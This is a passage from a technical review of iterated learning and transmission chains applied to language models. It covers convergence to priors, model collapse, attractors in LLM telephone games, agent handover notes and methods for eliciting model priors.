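The theorem also assumes that learners get no evidence about the language itself from outside the chain. Beppu and Griffiths (2009) considered learners who see such evidence as well as a predecessor's output. In the earlier two-language example, the prior for L1 was 0.6 and 10% of utterances contained mistakes. Suppose each learner now hears one utterance from the previous learner and one from an outsider who always speaks L2, and treats both as samples of the same language. The share of L1 then settles at 24% instead of 60%. With three outside utterances per generation, it settles at 4%.

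More data from within the chain does not cancel the effect of outside data, as with the single outside example in the previous section. If the previous learner supplies three utterances instead of one, a single outside utterance still keeps L1 at 24%.

### Preserving the first speaker's language

A chain can also avoid converging to the prior without any outside data, if the amount of data passed on keeps growing. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) imagine a speaker of Quenya, a language Tolkien invented, teaching it to an English speaker, who teaches it to another, and so on. If every course has the same length and English dominates the learners' prior, the students will eventually be teaching each other English. Chazelle and Wang ask how much longer the courses must become for Quenya to survive. They call a chain self-sustaining if every learner, however late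 in the chain, acquires the original language with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

For a finite list of languages, it is enough if the learner in generation t receives this many utterances:

m_t = (4 / D²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p))

Here n is the number of languages, p is the prior probability of the original one, and ε is the acceptable risk of losing it, such as 5%. D measures how different the original language is from its closest rival:

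D² = 1 − (Σ_d √(P(d | original) × P(d | rival)))²

D is 0 if speakers of the two languages say the same things equally often, and 1 if no utterance could come from both.

In the two-language example, D² is 0.64. If the chain starts with L2 and the acceptable risk is 5%, the formula gives about 29 utterances for the first learner, 43 for the tenth, 58 for the hundredth and 72 for the thousandth. Each tenfold increase in a learner's position in the chain adds about 14 utterances. These numbers are guaranteed to be enough, but smaller ones may also work.

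Logarithmic growth is enough because the chance of mistaking one language for another falls exponentially with the number of utterances. If that number is fixed, each generation adds the same small risk, and over enough generations the language is almost certain to be lost. If it grows with the logarithm of the generation number t, the risk in generation t shrinks in proportion to 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2 however many terms are added, so the total risk stays small.

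Continuous quantities are much harder to preserve. If learners are estimating a number and their prior is a bell curve centred away from the starting value, even a learner with excellent data ends up slightly closer to that centre than the teacher was. If the prior has the weight of one observation and each learner receives 100, half the original distance from the centre disappears in about 70 generations. To keep the average close to its starting value forever, the sample size has to grow slightly faster than the generation number, so the thousandth learner needs more than a thousand times as much data as the first.

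The requirement drops to little more than logarithmic growth if each learner picks a random teacher from all earlier generations, including the original one. In this version, individual estimates can still scatter around the right average. Keeping old training data and sampling from it would be a natural equivalent in self-training.

Chazelle and Wang note that if a chain starts with a mixture of languages, growing samples can keep other languages from taking over, but they don't preserve the proportions within the mixture. This matters for language models because their text mixes many styles, opinions and phrasings. A self-training loop could retain most of these while their frequencies changed considerably.

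### From human languages to model collapse

Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths, who had worked on human language, responded to Shumailov and colleagues' results on model collapse in a one-page letter, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (*Nature*, September 2024). In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) summarise the letter's argument that human languages also pass from learner to learner, and that the need to be expressive may prevent both convergence on a few common, uninformative sentences and a growing number of unintelligible ones.

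The argument follows from the experiments with artificial languages. A model that only learns from text and produces more of it resembles a participant in the unfiltered chains, where nothing penalised the loss of a distinction. If someone had to act on the model's output, and the next model learned only from output that worked, vague text would be less likely to reach the next model. The letter's analogy with people does not settle whether this holds for language models, which has to be tested empirically.

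Kouwenhoven and colleagues had language models play a version of the communication game. The 27 pictures differed in shape, colour and number of objects, and the first labels were again random. Players learned 15 labels, then spent four rounds describing pictures to each other and picking the right one out of four. At the end, they labelled all 27. Fifteen games were between two people, fifteen between two instances of Meta's Llama 3 70B, and fifteen between a person and the model. The model's weights never changed. Its prompt contained the current vocabulary, and each new label it produced replaced the old one.

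The human pairs improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the last, while the model pairs coordinated well from the first round but did not improve. In the final test, 84% of the labels in the human languages were distinct, compared with 62% in the models' languages, and the models' labels were also longer. So communication did not stop the models from losing distinctions, which is some evidence against the letter's proposal.

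Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the instruction to communicate successfully may have been too weak, or that the wrong pictures were often different enough from the right one for a vague label to work. Another possible explanation is that the procedure strengthened the pressure towards simplicity relative to the pressure to be clear. When a model described a picture during the game, its prompt left out the current label for that picture, so the model had to work out a label from the others, in effect relearning part of the language at every turn.

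The games between people and models were less successful, with 66% of guesses correct, but the resulting languages had more distinct and shorter labels, closer to those of the human pairs. Nine of the fifteen people believed their partner was human. These mixed pairs also violate the theorem's assumption that all learners share a prior. In the chains that Navarro and colleagues analysed in *When extremists win*, the learners with the strongest biases had disproportionate influence. If people have stronger preferences about labels than the model does, the same mechanism could explain why the mixed languages resembled the human ones.

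No new learner entered any of these games, so they correspond to the communication-only condition of the 2015 study rather than to a full chain. But they show that a task that preserves distinctions when people communicate may not preserve them when models do.

### Is a filter just another bias?

Someone who favours the first account could answer that a filter is itself a bias. If people or programs discard certain outputs, the chain still converges on preferences, which now include those built into the filter. Ren and colleagues take this approach in their proof, where they treat the interaction phase as a new prior.

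This is correct for filters that rule out whole hypotheses. If samplers choose only among the languages that a filter allows, the convergence theorem applies with the old prior restricted to those languages. But the filter doesn't determine the result by itself. In the 2015 simulation, 24 languages were unambiguous, and a filter against ambiguity would not favor any of them over the others. If it alone decided the outcome, two thirds of the chains would end with arbitrary lists. The learners' preference for simplicity selects the compositional languages from those that remain.

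A filter can also fail to overcome the learners' bias. In Ren and colleagues' acronym chains, common words often became more frequent even when the filter passed on only uncommon ones.

Many filters in self-training discard individual outputs, as the one in the 2008 experiment did, and these are harder to describe as a prior. In an earlier example, half of the utterances that fit L2 disappeared without the learners' knowledge, and the share of L1 settled at 72% with one utterance per generation. With three it settles at 89%, because the learners treat each surviving utterance as fair evidence and the distortion accumulates. Samplers with a fixed prior would settle at the same share however many utterances they heard, so no single prior can represent this filter.

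Describing a filter as a bias fits best when a model judges its own output, because the filter then has the same biases as the learner. In Ren and colleagues' rule-induction task, checking rules with a separate program helped more reliably than having the models check their own rules.

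## Telephone games with language models and the idea of attractors

Applying any of the four accounts to a language model requires some idea of the model's prior, and researchers disagree about what that is. Cultural attraction theory lets them study chains without settling the question. The theory goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber in the 1980s and concerns the changes people make when they pass something on. If those changes tend in the same direction, the material moves towards stable forms, called attractors, that stay the same when retold.

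Suppose a recipe passes from cook to cook by word of mouth, and the original baking time is 55 minutes. Eventually someone says "an hour", and the next cook has little reason to change that. Recipes that began at 50 or 65 minutes will probably end up at an hour too. The cause might be a liking for round numbers, poor memory or the markings on kitchen timers, but we can apply the theory without knowing which.

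In the Bayesian account of iterated learning, the learner's hypothesis evolves and converges on the prior. Perez and colleagues instead track a measurable property of the text, such as its length, and define an attractor as the value at which the property stops changing. They think it may be a mistake to assume that language models have priors in the way people do, and they cite research on how models take on different perspectives and roles. However, an attractor only describes where the property settles. Someone who knows a learner's prior can work out what should happen if each generation receives twice as much data, but an attractor measured under one instruction cannot be used to predict the result under another.

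Telephone games with language models don't change the models' weights, so the results cannot show how a chain behaves when its outputs are used to retrain the model.

### Human-like preferences in retold stories

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. It used material from five psychology studies in which people had favoured certain kinds of content when retelling a story. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave each story to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and asked for a shorter summary, then gave the summary back with the same request. Each story went through five chains of three steps, a length that *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes as standard in experiments with people.

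In one story, a wife cooks for a dinner party with her husband's boss, which fits a gender stereotype, but first goes out for drinks with friends, which does not. Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured what proportion of each kind of information survived. The last column gives the estimated difference, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Material | Content with the advantage | Compared with | Difference |
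|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner party | Fits a gender stereotype | Does not fit it | 0.058 |
| Flight to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| Flight to Australia, ambiguous details | Negative interpretation | Other outcomes | 0.183 |
| A student's day | Social information, such as an affair | Other information, such as the weather | 0.321 |
| Report on running shoes and other products | Threats, such as sprained ankles | Other statements | 0.523 |
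| Same reports without the threats | Negative statements | Neutral statements | 0.070 |
| Two creation myths | Negative, social or biologically strange events | Other content | 0.076 |

ChatGPT favoured the same content as people in every comparison. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute this to the training text, where such content is probably common because people tend to keep and spread it. But the match was not exact. People had at first retained more of the details that broke the stereotype and only later favoured those that fitted it, while ChatGPT favoured the details that fitted it from the first step. ChatGPT also retained gossip better than other social information, which people had not done.

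The experiment is better evidence about summarising than about transmission chains. Most of the change happened in the first step and the story stayed broadly the same afterwards. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a single summary would have been enough to reveal the biases. Counting only what survives also misses what a reteller adds. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* included invented material in its analysis and found, using ratings from 1,068 people, that the emotions in the retellings stayed stable. A reteller might keep the bad news but add enough new material to balance it.

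### Measuring an attractor

Perez and colleagues made the chains much longer and varied the starting text. They chose ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments, all written by people, to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Six models rephrased each text, continued it or wrote something inspired by it: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They ran every combination of text, model and task five times, which produced 1,800 chains of 50 generations each.

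Software scored every text on four measures. A classifier estimated the probability that the text was rude or disrespectful. The positivity score, which runs from −1 to 1, came from a dictionary of words rated as positive or negative. Difficulty was roughly the years of schooling a reader would need, estimated from the length of the text's sentences and words. Length was the number of characters.

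For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues compared the score at the end of each chain with the score of the original text, and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s measures how much of the original difference between texts remains. If two texts start one point apart, they end s points apart on average. The intercept I is the average final value for a text that starts at 0.

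If another 50 generations had the same effect as the first 50, one could use the formula again with the final value as the new starting value. When s lies between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to the one value that the formula leaves unchanged:

position = I / (1 − s)

Perez and colleagues call this the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s, so a strength close to 1 means that the starting value has almost no effect on where the chain ends up.

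Suppose texts with a positivity of −0.8 end at 0.3 on average, and texts with a positivity of 0.8 end at 0.7. The gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4, so s is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. A text starting at 0 would end halfway between 0.3 and 0.7, so I is 0.5. The attractor's position is therefore 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67, and its strength is 0.75.

| Starting positivity | After 50 generations | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
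| −0.8 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The last two columns are extrapolations, since Perez and colleagues stopped at 50 generations. They tested the method by estimating attractors from the first ten generations and comparing the estimates with the texts after 50. They judged by eye that the predictions were good enough.

### Freer tasks and stronger attractors

One of the original texts was a furious message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it was still a message ending a friendship, though a much politer one. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it became an appeal for empathy and authentic connection. After 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a friend who had died.

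The fitted attractors follow the same pattern. They were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, an estimated difference of 0.22 to 0.42. Perez and colleagues then asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", and attractors again became stronger as the model got more freedom, except for length. One would expect this from the Bayesian theory too. A model that rephrases passes on most of what it receives, much like a learner who hears many utterances, so the original text influences the chain for longer.

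Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. But toxicity after one generation poorly predicted toxicity later in the chain, so a developer who tested only single outputs could pick the wrong model for a long chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine generations Llama's were much less toxic.

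Rephrasing largely preserved the original spread of positivity, while the two freer tasks had more positive attractors. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o mini. Perez and colleagues also mixed Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in the same chain. The mixed chains often had an attractor between those of the two models, but not always, so averaging the two models' attractors does not reliably predict where a mixed chain will go.

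In Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors when the task was to rephrase a text or take inspiration from it, but not when the task was to continue it. Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a constrained task less constrained, whereas continuing a text has few constraints to begin with. This is compatible with the finding that low temperatures make a chain exaggerate its prior, because exaggeration affects where the attractor lies, while the attractor's strength is how fast the influence of the starting text fades.

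Perez and colleagues also compared two base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions. The models were Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Instruction training had these effects:

| Property | Position of the attractor | Strength of the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Little change | Stronger |
| Positivity | Little change | No clear change reported |
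| Difficulty | Higher | Weaker |
| Length | Lower | No clear change reported |

Toxicity and positivity may have moved so little because developers had already filtered the base models' training text. Perez and colleagues suggest that instruction training strengthens an attractor when people agree on what they want, as with toxicity, and weakens it when their preferences vary. This fits the results, but it is a guess, because the results cover only two models and four properties. Base models are also worse at following instructions, so some of the difference between base and instruction-trained models may come from chains in which the base model didn't do the task.

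### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran 100 chains of 100 retellings for each starting text. At each step, a fresh instance received the previous message with the instruction to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

One text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries. On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces of information tracked in it survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 retellings. The city's name survived in every chain, but quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared within a few retellings.

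The clearest attractor was for certainty. Ten texts presented the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their initial assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 out of 10. After 100 retellings, the averages for the ten texts were all close to 4.4 and within 0.6 points of each other. In Perez and colleagues' terms, s was roughly 0.1.

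Emotions did not converge in this way. Five posts announced the same change of job and move to Seattle, each with a different emotion. A language model judged which emotion best described each retelling and rated how positive it was from 1 to 7. After the hundredth retelling, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to share the information with a human reader.

| Original emotion | Positivity at the start | Positivity after 100 retellings | Same emotion after 100 retellings | Same emotion after the version for a human |
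|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 1.21 | 2.05 | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 1.28 | 2.24 | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 7.00 | 6.81 | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 7.00 | 6.75 | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 1.01 | 4.09 | 4% | 1% |

Disgust mostly turned into hope or anxiety, and hope into joy. Anger and joy stayed far apart, so the texts did not all move towards a single emotional tone.

How much of an argument survives can also depend on what else is in the text. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara used arguments about housing and about a controversial speaker on campus. When strong and weak arguments shared a text, 25% of the strong arguments' content survived, compared with 14% of the weak arguments' content. When each argument had its own text, the difference was small for housing, and for the speaker the weak arguments kept slightly more of their content. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about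 equally well.

About 200 people per experiment then read either an original text or a version that had gone through the whole chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, and readers of the retold version 42%. The gap mostly reflects what the text had lost. For example, the retold version left out the councilman who had voted against the plan, and hardly anyone who read it could name him. Readers also rated the texts. After retelling, the rating for presenting both sides fairly fell from 6.5 to 4.5 out of 7 for a text with arguments about the speaker, and emotional posts seemed less genuine. Yet people found the retold sweetener texts more credible and trustworthy. The original sweetener texts were deliberately too hesitant or too certain, however, so this may show that people dislike extreme wording, not that retelling makes ordinary text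 more persuasive.

### What a fitted line can hide

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for all 72 combinations of model, task and property, but this is less informative than it sounds. Any straight line with a slope other than 1 has a value that the formula leaves unchanged, and applying the formula repeatedly leads to that value whenever the slope is between −1 and 1. The researchers chose starting texts that covered a wide range of each property, so the final texts were unlikely to be even further apart, which made a slope below 1 likely from the outset.

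The strength of an attractor is better evidence that a model's errors have a preferred direction. If they had none, as with learners who reproduce the frequencies they hear, the average final value would equal the initial one, so the slope of final values against initial values would be 1 and the strength would be 0. A strength well above 0 is hard to explain by drift alone. A strength only slightly above 0 is weak evidence, because texts with extreme scores tend to score less extremely after almost any rewording.

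A fitted line also describes averages, and individual chains may end far from them. With both Llama models, positivity scores split into two groups. In a hypothetical example, half the texts start at −0.8 and half at 0.8. All end at either −0.6 or 0.6, and three quarters of each half stay on the side where they started. The texts that started at −0.8 then end at −0.3 on average, and those that started at 0.8 end at 0.3. The fitted line has an attractor at 0 with a strength of 0.63, although no text ends there. Perez and colleagues report a lower positivity attractor for Llama 3 8B than for four of the other models, which may only mean that more of its chains ended in the lower group.

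The emotional posts show how this can make a prediction wrong. A line fitted to their five pairs of positivity scores has a slope of 0.68 and an intercept of 2.0, which puts the attractor at about 6.2 out of 7. Angry posts should therefore become cheerful after enough retellings, but 94% of them still read as angry after 100.

Chains split in a similar way in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment on personal data, though the average rating doesn't show it. The original text described three views about how organisations should handle such data, and presented them as views that people hold. A language model rated the retellings from 1, for a text that presents people's viewpoints, to 5, for one that provides an analytical framework. The average rose from 1.3 to 3.3. The standard deviation, which measures spread, was 1.88, close to the maximum of about 1.98 for ratings with that average. Most ratings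 must therefore have been near 1 or 5, which means that many chains kept the original framing, many others abandoned it, and few fell in between.

A text's initial score on the measured property does not always determine its final score. Ghafouri and Ferrara also retold posts with five levels of emotional intensity. One that started at 5.1 out of 7 ended at 1.5, while a milder one that started at 4.0 ended at 3.2. A rising line relating initial to final intensity cannot describe this reversal, so something other than initial intensity, perhaps the particular wording, must have made the difference.

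### From an attractor to an amplified bias

Perez and colleagues warn that repetition could amplify biases too small to notice in a single output. As evidence, they show that scores later in a chain usually had a different distribution from scores after one generation, especially for more open-ended tasks. This shows that changes accumulate, but not that the chain goes beyond the model's own bias.

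In the two-language example, if samplers hear one utterance per generation, the share of L1 in the next generation is 0.222 + 0.63 × the present share. Treating this as Perez and colleagues' line gives an attractor at 0.222 / 0.37 = 0.6, which is the prior. For maximisers who hear two utterances, the line is 0.19 + 0.8 × the present share, and the attractor is at 0.95. If the first speaker uses L2, both chains have only about 20% L1 after one generation and far more later, so both would look like a small bias building up. But the samplers only reach their prior, while the maximisers exaggerate it. Telling the two apart requires a separate measurement of the prior, which attraction theory leaves out.

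Chains can also lose variety because of how they begin. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or AI agent handled each stage and saw only the writing prompt and the previous stage's output. The 427 stories included some written entirely by people, some entirely by AI, and some in which a person took over a single role.

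Readers rated the AI stories as more creative than the human ones, but the AI stories were more alike. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories were as creative as those written entirely by AI and more varied, and they stayed more varied through the later stages. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what they received, whereas people more often removed or transformed it. Much of the similarity therefore seems to have come from the AI's plans. The chain had only six stages, however, and the result may not hold for 50 generations of free continuation.

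### The effect of the instruction

An attractor depends on both the model and its instructions. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, anxiety survived 100 retellings between AI agents almost intact, but when the model was instructed to address a human reader in the last step, more than half of the anxious posts became hopeful. Some of the attractors in their other experiments may also depend heavily on the prompt. A model that has to pass on "the important parts" of an article will leave things out, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield's request for a shorter summary has the same effect.

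*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of 576 social simulations with language models, repeated a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. The original prompt told the agents to do this "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster, so the instruction partly explains why transmission was faithful in the original game.

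A third version told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The review found no significant difference between these chains and those with no instruction about accuracy, and presents this as further evidence that the accuracy phrase had been suppressing a natural tendency to distort. This overstates the evidence, because the estimated difference was 0.044, larger than the 0.011 between chains with and without the accuracy phrase, but much less precise. The data are compatible with a considerable difference between asking for errors and saying nothing about accuracy.

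*The PIMMUR Principles* mainly concerns studies that use language models as stand-ins for people. It criticises telephone games, including the one by Perez and colleagues, because the agents only paraphrase a text in front of them, while people have to remember it. This is a good reason not to treat these chains as copies of Bartlett's. Forgetting made the pictures simpler in Tamariz and Kirby's drawing chains, but language models change texts they can see in full. The objection does not affect claims about what happens when models pass text to each other.

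### Handing over what an agent has learned

In a telephone game, all the information is there at the start, and the chain can only preserve or distort it. By contrast, AI agents working on long tasks often leave a summary for a successor, which reads it, learns something new from the work and writes the next summary. Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using six current models from two providers.

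Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The layout changes with each attempt, or life, so memorising a sequence of moves is useless. Each life earns a score from 0 to 5. The complete rules of any game fit in a note of 300 characters, and all six models scored at least 4.6 on average after reading one.

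In the basic chain, eight agents play one life each. Each agent reads the previous agent's note of at most 300 characters, plays, and writes a new one. Liu compared this with a single agent that plays all eight lives and remembers everything, and with two chains in between. The table shows the scores of one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where the basic chain fell furthest behind.

| What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can see | Average score, lives 5 to 8 |
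|---|---|---|
| A note of 300 characters | The last note and the writer's own life | 1.65 |
| A note of 300 characters | Complete records of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Complete records of every life so far | No note | 4.29 |
| The same agent continues with its own memories | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full records did as well as the agent that had played all the lives. Shortening the records to 300 characters lowered scores somewhat, and writing each summary from the previous summary lowered them far more.

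Choosing the ten worst games makes the effect look larger than it usually is. Over all 56 games, the same model scored 3.77 in the basic chain and 4.41 with full memory, and giving the writers the complete records accounted for 0.39 of that 0.64-point difference. But every model did worse in the chain than with full memory. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its own experience did not reach its successors, and for most models the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life.

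The notes help explain why. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Some rules can be found only by comparing several lives. An agent that has seen one life doesn't know which of its observations will matter, so it leaves them out, and its successor has no earlier observations to compare with its own. Asking the writers to record evidence, revise the old note or keep a list of open questions made little difference. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters helped, probably because the writers then included observations as well as conclusions.

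Liu describes this as a version of the loss of evidence that iterated learning predicts, but the resemblance is only partial. A chain returning to a prior should gradually replace what it learned with the model's expectations, whereas these chains kept improving because every agent gained new evidence from its own life. They also did not fill up with shared misconceptions. Across all the games, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes misstated only about 6% of the rules but omitted many more. These omissions were the main problem, and they shrank when writers could return to the original records, much as learners in one of Chazelle and Wang's chains preserve an average better when they learn from all earlier generations.

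## What counts as a language model's prior

Developers train a language model in stages, and a chain can restart from the end of any of them. The learner's prior depends on the starting point, so the prediction that a chain will converge on the prior gives a different outcome for each one.

A network with random weights has read nothing. Its prior consists of what its architecture (how its parts connect) and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights) make easy to learn. The slight preference for monotone quantifiers in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* is a bias of this kind. A pretrained model, or base model, has also learned from its pretraining text. In Bayesian terms, the posterior from one stage of learning becomes the prior for the next:

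P(h | pretraining text) ∝ P(pretraining text | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Instruction tuning then multiplies in another factor:

P(h | pretraining text, tuning data) ∝ P(tuning data | h) × P(h | pretraining text)

For example, a model's default spelling could be "colour" or "color". A network with random weights favours neither, so each has a prior of 50%. Pretraining on mostly American text lowers "colour" to 20%. A British company then tunes the model on examples that favour "colour" by 36 to 1, which raises it to 90%, because 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 and 7.2 / (7.2 + 0.8) = 0.9. In a reset chain of samplers, "colour" would be the default in 50%, 20% or 90% of generations in the long run, depending on which of the three models each generation starts from and regardless of the spelling in the first text.

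| Each generation starts from | What the prior contains | What a long reset chain preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Preferences of the architecture and optimiser | Patterns that the network finds easy to learn | The language, facts and values in the first text |
| A base model | The same, plus the pretraining text | The knowledge, styles and attitudes of the pretraining text, in the base model's proportions | Whatever the first text added, including the values of a tuned model that wrote it |
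| An instruction-tuned model | The same, plus the tuning data | The tuned model's habits and values as well | Whatever in the first text the tuned model would not write unprompted |

The claim that a chain "converges on its biases instead of its training data" is ambiguous. If each model in the chain starts from random weights, everything people wrote eventually disappears. If each starts from a base model, most of the biases were themselves learned from earlier training data, and only the text that started the chain disappears.

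The table assumes samplers, no filter and no outside data. It also treats each stage of training as an exact Bayesian update, which real training may not be.

### Reading out GPT-4's priors

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths used transmission chains to measure the priors of a finished model, GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 reads a man's current age and predicts how long he will live. If it predicts 80, a computer picks a new age at random between 1 and 80, and GPT-4 makes a new prediction from that age. If GPT-4 samples its predictions from its posterior, they should eventually follow its prior for men's lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at a temperature of 1.

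They chose most of the tasks because psychologists had already measured people's priors in the same way.

| Task | Steps until the chains had converged | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly a protein switches a gene on | 7 | Similar |
| How strongly a protein prevents a gene from switching on | 8 | Similar |
| Share of heads in coin flips | 1 | Described as a match |
| Men's lifespans | 2 | Same peak |
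| Film earnings | 11 | Same peak |
| Length of poems | 10 | Same peak |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 8 | Same peak, different distribution |
| Film running times | 5 | Same peak |
| Baking times for cakes | 3 | Same peak |
| Dates of superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a Mars colony | 5, 5 and 9 | No human data |

Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. Estimates of pharaohs' reigns were an exception. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's estimates were more accurate.

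It is doubtful that GPT-4's prior for coin flips matches people's. GPT-4's estimates moved towards 0 and 100 heads, and Zhu and Griffiths compare them with human chains in which people chose between two words for an object. In Reali and Griffiths' experiments, people's word choices also went to extremes, but nine of the ten chains with coins moved towards an even split, so GPT-4's responses about coins roughly resembled people's responses about words.

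They checked convergence with a Mann–Whitney U test, which detects whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. This check is weak for coins because the estimates spread out in both directions at once, which hardly affects the test. That may be why the test indicated convergence after one step even though the distribution kept changing.

A better test of a prior is whether it predicts answers outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for further judgments about genes and proteins, with samples of 8, 16 or 32 DNA fragments instead of always 16. They then compared its answers with those of a Bayesian model that used the prior from the chains. The correlation was 0.86 when the protein switched the gene on and 0.79 when it prevented this. The measured prior improved the predictions only a little, since a model that gave all strengths of the protein's effect equal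 prior probability reached 0.85 and 0.72, and its typical error in the second case was slightly smaller than that of the model with the measured prior.

The forecasts may also fail to reflect GPT-4's prior. GPT-4 was given the year in which an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, had been reached and predicted the year of superhuman AI. The computer then picked a new milestone year between 2024 and that prediction. The median forecasts were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. But a program that always adds ten years to the milestone would settle at a median of about 2043 from any starting year, even though it contains no estimate of when either event will happen. Such a program violates the theorem's assumption that the learner treats the milestone as equally likely to have come at any time between 2024 and the event.

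Cui and Yu's check, which varies the starting point, would not detect this program. They found a similar case in their own experiments, where GPT-4o's coin-flip chains ended near 100 heads from every start. The model avoided predicting 0 heads, so the chains could leave that extreme but not the other. Cui and Yu doubt that this result reflects a belief that coins always land heads.

All these chains measure the prior a model uses when it responds to a prompt. Zhu and Griffiths distinguish responding to a prompt from learning that changes the weights, and the two could have different biases. The prior GPT-4 uses for coins in a prompt may not predict how training on its own text about coins would change the model.

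### Measuring a prior without a chain

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, used a more direct method on three small instruction-tuned models, two versions of Gemma 3 and one of Llama 3.2. They gave each model random letters and asked which shift cipher had produced them. A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Random letters don't favor any of the 26 possible shifts, so the probabilities the model assigns to the answers should reveal its prior.

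None of the models treated the shifts as equally likely. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three. If so, pretraining text clearly shaped the model's prior, since nothing in a network's architecture favours the number three.

Their statistical model splits each answer into a prior, the evidence in the prompt, and noise:

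yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

Here yᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gives each answer and the probability it gives a reference answer for prompt i. The prior u is the same for all prompts, and δᵢ is the evidence in prompt i. Cheng and colleagues used only prompts without evidence, so δᵢ is zero and the estimate of u is essentially the model's average answer. This is a reasonable measure of what a model favours without evidence, but it doesn't show how the model would combine that preference with evidence.

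They also applied the method to questions about people that the text does not answer. The model could choose the stereotypical answer, the opposite, or "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had about the same standard bias score on disability and religion, but the estimated priors were quite different. On disability, the model rarely chose "unknown" and often guessed in both directions. On religion, it mostly chose "unknown", but its remaining answers leaned towards the stereotype.

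The experiments on exaggeration lacked a separate measurement like this, but Cheng and colleagues did not run chains to compare with theirs.

### Are language models Bayesian?

The convergence theorem requires learners to update by Bayes' rule, and there is good evidence that language models often don't. One test is whether a model's own guesses change its probabilities. If a Bayesian gives an answer a probability of 60%, guessing repeatedly should not change that figure on average, because the guesses contain no new information. In other words, the probability should be a martingale. Falck and colleagues (2024) found that language models violated this condition in artificial tasks and concluded that they are not Bayesian in general.

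In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then became stable. Giving it five independently sampled answers at the start removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues see the martingale violation as largely temporary, though they note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. The result is less reassuring for transmission chains, because a fresh instance sees only its predecessor's output. If that output is short, every generation may be in the unstable phase.

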